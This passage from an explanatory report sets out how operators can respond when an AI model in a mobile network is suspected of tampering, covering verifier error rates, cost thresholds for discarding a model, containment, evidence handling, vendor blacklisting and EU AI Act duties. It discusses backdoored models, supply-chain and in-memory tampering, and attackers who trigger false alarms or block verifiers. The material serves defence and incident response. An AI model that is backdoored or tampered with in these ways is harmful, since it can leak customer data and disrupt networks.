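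Shared monitoring data makes this unlikely. In Nokia's design, the verifier receives the same records that raised the alarm. If a badly run maintenance job keeps the processor busy at three in the morning, the phone company's software will register unexplained activity, and so will a verifier reading the same log. Suppose the verifier still wrongly flags 2 percent of intact models overall, but 30 percent of those that have set off the alarm. It then flags about 15 intact models along with the 8.55 tampered ones, and only 37 percent of its positive verdicts are right, which is hardly better than with no local alarm.

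The verifier can make its errors more independent of the alarm's by relying on evidence the alarm did not use, such as a comparison of the weights with a clean copy or a replay on its own machine. The phone company can help by withholding its own conclusion and its "abnormal trust score" until the verifier reaches a first opinion. Nokia lets the company send both with the request, which could easily sway an unsure verifier.

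### How common tampering is

Nobody knows what share of models in mobile networks have been tampered with, and the chance that a positive verdict is right depends heavily on that share. In the scan by Ali and Case, 41 of 145,000 public models were malicious, or about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, only 1.3 percent of positive verdicts would be right without a local alarm, and about 19 percent with one. Their tool missed some malicious files in tests, so the real rate is probably higher.

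Among language models served over an interface, however, Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 endpoints gave answers that differed from those of the original weights. If 11 in 31 services had an unauthorised change, a single positive verdict would be right 96 percent of the time. Some of the differences may have been authorised or accidental, so 96 percent is an upper estimate.

An anomaly can also be real without being an attack. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports an analysis of 169 AI incidents covered in the media between 1988 and 2021, 95 percent of which involved no attacker. The sample leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, and it ends before language models came into wide use. Still, the finding is a good reason to look for faults and drift before accusing anyone.

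### The threshold for discarding

Let p be the probability that the model is tampered with, C_d the cost of discarding an intact model, and C_k the cost of keeping a tampered one. Discarding is a mistake if the model is intact, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_d. Keeping the model is a mistake if somebody has tampered with it, so that costs p × C_k on average. Discarding is cheaper when

p > C_d / (C_d + C_k).

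The first example is the cell-load model, with invented costs. The phone company still has its older forecasting method, which uses more electricity but works. Discarding an intact model would cost about €20,000 in power and reinstallation, while keeping a tampered one would cost about €180,000 in leaked data and dropped calls. Discarding the model therefore has the lower expected cost when the probability of tampering is above 20,000 / (20,000 + 180,000), or 10 percent. Even a positive verdict with a 32 percent chance of being right justifies discarding it.

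The local alarm alone gives a probability of 15 percent, which is also above the threshold. The company should therefore take the model out of service as soon as the alarm goes off and use the older method until the verdict arrives. Discarding the model after a positive verdict would still be the right decision if the estimates were fairly far off. For example, if the harm from a tampered model were half as great, the threshold would rise to 18 percent, and the company would still discard the model.

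Now suppose the model controls remote sites that run on solar panels and batteries, and the company has no older method to return to. Without forecasts, the equipment stays on all night and the batteries run out before morning. Discarding an intact model would cost €900,000 in outages, and keeping a tampered one would cost €300,000. The threshold for discarding the model is now a 75 percent probability of tampering. If the company can only keep or discard the model, it should keep it after a 32 percent verdict and discard it after a 90 percent one.

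They seldom are. The company could block all the container's outside connections and add a rule that no forecast may switch off the last transmitter at a site. Suppose these limits cost €10,000 to set up and reduce the harm from a tampered model to €60,000.

| Choice | Expected cost if p is 32% | Expected cost if p is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model unchanged | €97,000 | €269,000 |
| Discard it | €608,000 | €93,000 |
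| Keep it with both limits | €29,000 | €64,000 |

Keeping the model with limits is the cheapest choice in both cases, and discarding it becomes cheaper only when p is above about 93 percent. This result assumes that the limits work as well as the company expects. If the tampered model could do its damage through forecasts that look reasonable, the limits might hardly reduce the harm.

The phone company should also count harm to other people. If the container leaks records of where customers were, the customers bear much of the harm, so a threshold based only on the company's own losses would be too high.

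### Choosing a response

Understanding why an AI system failed can take weeks. Brennen, of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm serving US intelligence agencies, therefore recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. The plan sets out how to handle the system while people investigate. For the cell-load model, it might name the older forecasting method, the engineer who may switch to it at night, and the longest time the network can use that method.

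Similarly, the Japan AI Safety Institute, a government body, assumes in its *Release of the AI Incident Response Approach Book* that incidents will happen, and stresses detecting them early enough to limit the damage. In a summary of the book, the institute recommends observing a system's behaviour during operation and disconnecting the part that has gone wrong.

The main responses differ in how much they disrupt the service and whether the operator can undo them.

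| Response | When it is useful | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Retest with another method or verifier | A wrong decision would be expensive and the harm builds up slowly | The model may do harm in the meantime |
| Restrict what its outputs can trigger | The operator needs the model and knows which outputs would be dangerous | Wrong outputs within the limits |
| Isolate it from the network | The model may be leaking data or taking orders from outside | Wrong outputs, and data hidden in permitted answers |
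| Return to an earlier version | The change came after that version | Flaws the earlier version already had |
| Replace it with a different model | The producer or the training is suspect | The new model needs its own baseline and tests |
| Delete it | The evidence is safe and nobody needs the copy | Nobody can examine that copy again |

A retest can be worth a short delay. If a second verifier has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, another positive verdict raises the probability of tampering from 32 to 96 percent, and a negative one lowers it to 2.4 percent. Either result would put the probability well away from the 75 percent threshold for the battery-powered sites. Running the same program on the same file again would give the company almost no new information.

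Returning to an earlier version is quick, but the company has to know when the change happened. If the producer planted a backdoor two years ago, last month's version contains it too. If an intruder altered the container on the phone company's server, the previous version may be clean. But the intruder could alter that version too, so the company should rebuild the server first. An older version may also have security flaws that a later one fixed.

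Knowing the cause often allows a less drastic remedy than discarding the model. Reloading the approved file corrects a flipped bit, and restoring the approved system prompt undoes edits like those made to Grok's. A model affected by drift needs retraining. Replacing a backdoored model is usually safer than repairing it.

A customer of a hosted language model has fewer choices because it has no container to isolate. The insurance company that rents Llama-3 8B can send its requests to another provider, or stop using the assistant for anything that involves money or health while it asks the host for an explanation. It could also run the model on its own machines, since the weights are public. A customer of a closed model doesn't have that last option, so it should test a second provider's model before it needs one.

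### Keeping the evidence

Deleting a suspect model too early can make the original question unanswerable. The producer may appeal, a second verifier may need to repeat the tests, and other operators may want to compare their copies. The phone company can stop using the model immediately and still keep it in sealed storage.

Restarting the server also destroys evidence. An edit made only in the graphics processor's memory, as in Stealthium's demonstration, would be gone once the model reloaded the clean file. A sensible order for the phone company is:

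1. Move live traffic to the fallback and cut the container's outside connections, but leave it running.
2. Copy the contents of memory, including the graphics processor's.
3. Copy the container, the baseline and the logs, and note the versions of the software and the type of chip.
4. Compute a digest of every copy, have a second person sign the list, and store it on a separate system.
5. Record everybody who handles the copies from then on.

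A copy of the memory may contain the decrypted weights, which the supplier keeps secret. The company can encrypt the copy so that only the verifier can open it, and should agree on this with the supplier in the contract.

If the company cuts the connections first, malicious code may notice and erase itself. Leaving them open might show where the data are going, but more data would leave in the meantime. Brennen lists this choice between surveillance and interdiction among nine topics that an incident policy should cover, along with instructions for reproducing incidents and keeping a chain of custody. Cutting the connections is usually right for a container that leaks customers' data. If the only symptom is a strange forecast and the fallback is already running, the company can watch for longer.

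### Warning other operators

A supplier may have sold the same model to twenty networks, and if the fault came with the package, all of them have it. They can check quickly by searching for the file's digest if they keep a list of the models they run. *Defending AI Systems*, an incident-response framework from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), begins its preparation phase with such an inventory. Searching by digest will miss copies that were later quantized or fine-tuned, so the inventory should also record which model each entry was derived from.

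To help with the diagnosis, the phone company could also ask another network to run one of the strange inputs on its copy. If both files have the same digest but the other network's copy forecasts 60 instead of 20, the fault is probably in the phone company's server, software or memory. If both copies forecast 20, the package may be bad, or the forecast may be correct.

The company may not know who the other customers are. The producer knows, but has a commercial reason not to tell them. The contract could therefore allow the verifier to warn the other customers directly. In the United States, the cybersecurity agency CISA has published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI security incidents. A useful first warning would contain the digest, the version, the symptoms and the probability of tampering, without any customer data. If that probability is 32 percent, the verifier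 should describe the tampering as only suspected, because twenty networks might otherwise switch off a sound model.

### Telling the producer and blacklisting a vendor

The producer often knows best what a strange result means. It may recognise a known fault within minutes, or say that it moved its licence server. But if the producer is a suspect, an early message gives it time to replace the file in the repository or prepare an explanation. The phone company can reduce this risk by copying the evidence, including the repository's version, before it gets in touch. Once it has the copies, staying silent does more harm than good, because an innocent producer cannot protect its other customers from a problem it doesn't know about.

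Nokia also lets the verifier punish the vendor by blacklisting it. A single verdict is poor grounds for blacklisting. If a vendor supplies 20 intact models and the verifier checks all of them at a false positive rate of 2 percent, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33 percent. Requiring an independent local alarm first would lower this to about 2 percent. Large vendors would still face more false accusations than small ones because they supply more models.

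A correct verdict does not identify the culprit either. An intruder might have altered the package in the repository or on the phone company's own server, in which case the vendor is a victim. Before blacklisting the vendor, the operator should have evidence that the fault was in the package when the vendor signed it. Until then, the operator can stop accepting new versions of the affected model and keep using the vendor's other products.

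### If the verifier does not answer

A verifier may fail to answer because it is offline or overloaded, or because an attacker has cut the connection to it. The operator needs to choose a time limit and a default action beforehand. A missing answer should not be treated as a negative verdict, so the probability of tampering stays at 15 percent, the estimate after the local alarm. The phone company with a working fallback should keep using it. The company with the battery-powered sites should keep the model running with limits and call a second verifier.

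The default also matters because attackers can exploit it. If the model returns to full service when the time runs out, an intruder who has tampered with it only needs to block the verifier until then. If the phone company deletes the model instead, an attacker can disrupt the network by blocking the verifier after any false alarm. Limiting the model in ways the company can later reverse is safer than either default.

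### False alarms as a weapon

An attacker may find it easier to get an operator to shut down an intact model than to tamper with the model, and can do so without changing the weights. Someone with access to the server could run a program that uses the processor at night, making the container appear busy. Someone with a few hundred phones near the airport could create traffic patterns that push the forecasts outside their normal range. An attacker could also alter the baseline, so that every intact model fails to match it.

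Many false alarms also make real tampering harder to find. In the example with 1,000 models, the verifier receives about 59 requests and can finish in six days if it examines 10 models a day. If an attacker sets off alarms on 300 more intact models, the queue grows to 36 days, and the share of alarms that are real falls from 15 to 2.5 percent. Positive verdicts also become less reliable. At the same error rates, the verifier now flags about 7 intact models along with the 8.55 tampered ones, so only 55 percent of its positive verdicts are correct.

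The operator can protect itself by limiting how many models its software may shut down automatically in an hour and requiring a person's approval for any more. A limit slows the response to a real attack on many models at once, so it should apply to discarding and deleting models but not to cutting their outside connections. Cutting connections does little harm to a forecasting model that needs none.

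When many alarms go off at once, the operator should also look for a common cause. If six models from unrelated vendors fail their checks within ten minutes, somebody has more likely changed the baselines or the monitoring software than tampered with all six models. The operator should check the baselines and the software first. The verifier should start with the models that could do the most harm rather than with the oldest requests.

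The fallback needs protection too. An attacker who knows that every alarm brings back the older forecasting method could tamper with that method first and then set off an alarm.

### Guidance still in preparation

General guidance on computer security incidents is well established, but in 2026 US officials were still working out how to adapt it to AI. NIST's main guidance is Special Publication 800-61, last revised in 2025. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, prepared for a NIST workshop in May, Nelson (2026) asked which real incidents would justify changing it for AI. In a contribution to the same workshop (programme in NIST, 2026), Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services argued that every phase of a traditional response needs rethinking when the target is a model. The phases are preparation, detection and analysis, containment and recovery, and the work after the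 incident.

Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, propose two categories of incident. In an AI cybersecurity incident, somebody attacks the AI system, for example by poisoning its data or compromising its supply chain. In an AI-induced incident, the use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm without such an attack. NIST planned separate guidance for each.

An operator often cannot tell what caused a positive verdict. Forecasts that are too low may come from a planted backdoor or from a new airport terminal, and the security and data science teams might each assume the other is handling it. In both cases, the operator should first switch to the fallback, save the evidence and try to reproduce the fault. It should therefore put one person in charge until it knows the cause.

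### What the law requires

For some systems, the law replaces the operator's threshold. The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of critical digital infrastructure. A forecasting model used only to save electricity is probably not one of them, but a model whose failure could cut off emergency calls might be. The Act's "provider" is roughly the producer, and its "deployer" is the operator.

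| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployer | Suspend a system that may present a risk, and inform the provider and the authority | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authority | 2 August 2026 |

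The later dates come from an amendment that the European Union adopted in July 2026. The December 2027 date applies to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and the August 2028 date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendment kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, and the reporting duty in Article 73 follows that date. However, the amendment also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear how far authorities can enforce the reporting duty before those rules apply. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly.

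*Article 20* in the European Commission's consolidated text requires a provider to act immediately once it has reason to consider that its system does not conform to the Act. The provider must also tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers. A producer that received a convincing positive verdict therefore could not withhold that verdict from its other customers.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must suspend a system if it has reason to consider that normal use may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This is a lower threshold than the 75 percent set for the battery-powered sites. If that model counted as high-risk, the company could have to suspend it on a 32 percent verdict despite the outages, so the company would need a fallback before the duty takes effect. Deployers must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control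 for at least six months.

After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider, then the distributor and the authorities. This is awkward when the provider is the suspect. The phone company could not wait for a verdict before informing the provider, so it would need to be able to copy its evidence within minutes.

A serious incident requires actual harm, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so a positive verdict alone does not qualify. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must normally report a serious incident within 15 days after either the provider or the deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. These deadlines apply even if the verifier has not finished, but the provider may send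 an incomplete report and complete it later.

To protect evidence, Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that would alter the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. This would apply, for example, to retraining or pruning the only suspect copy to see whether the fault disappears.

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act requires them to do so within 72 hours.
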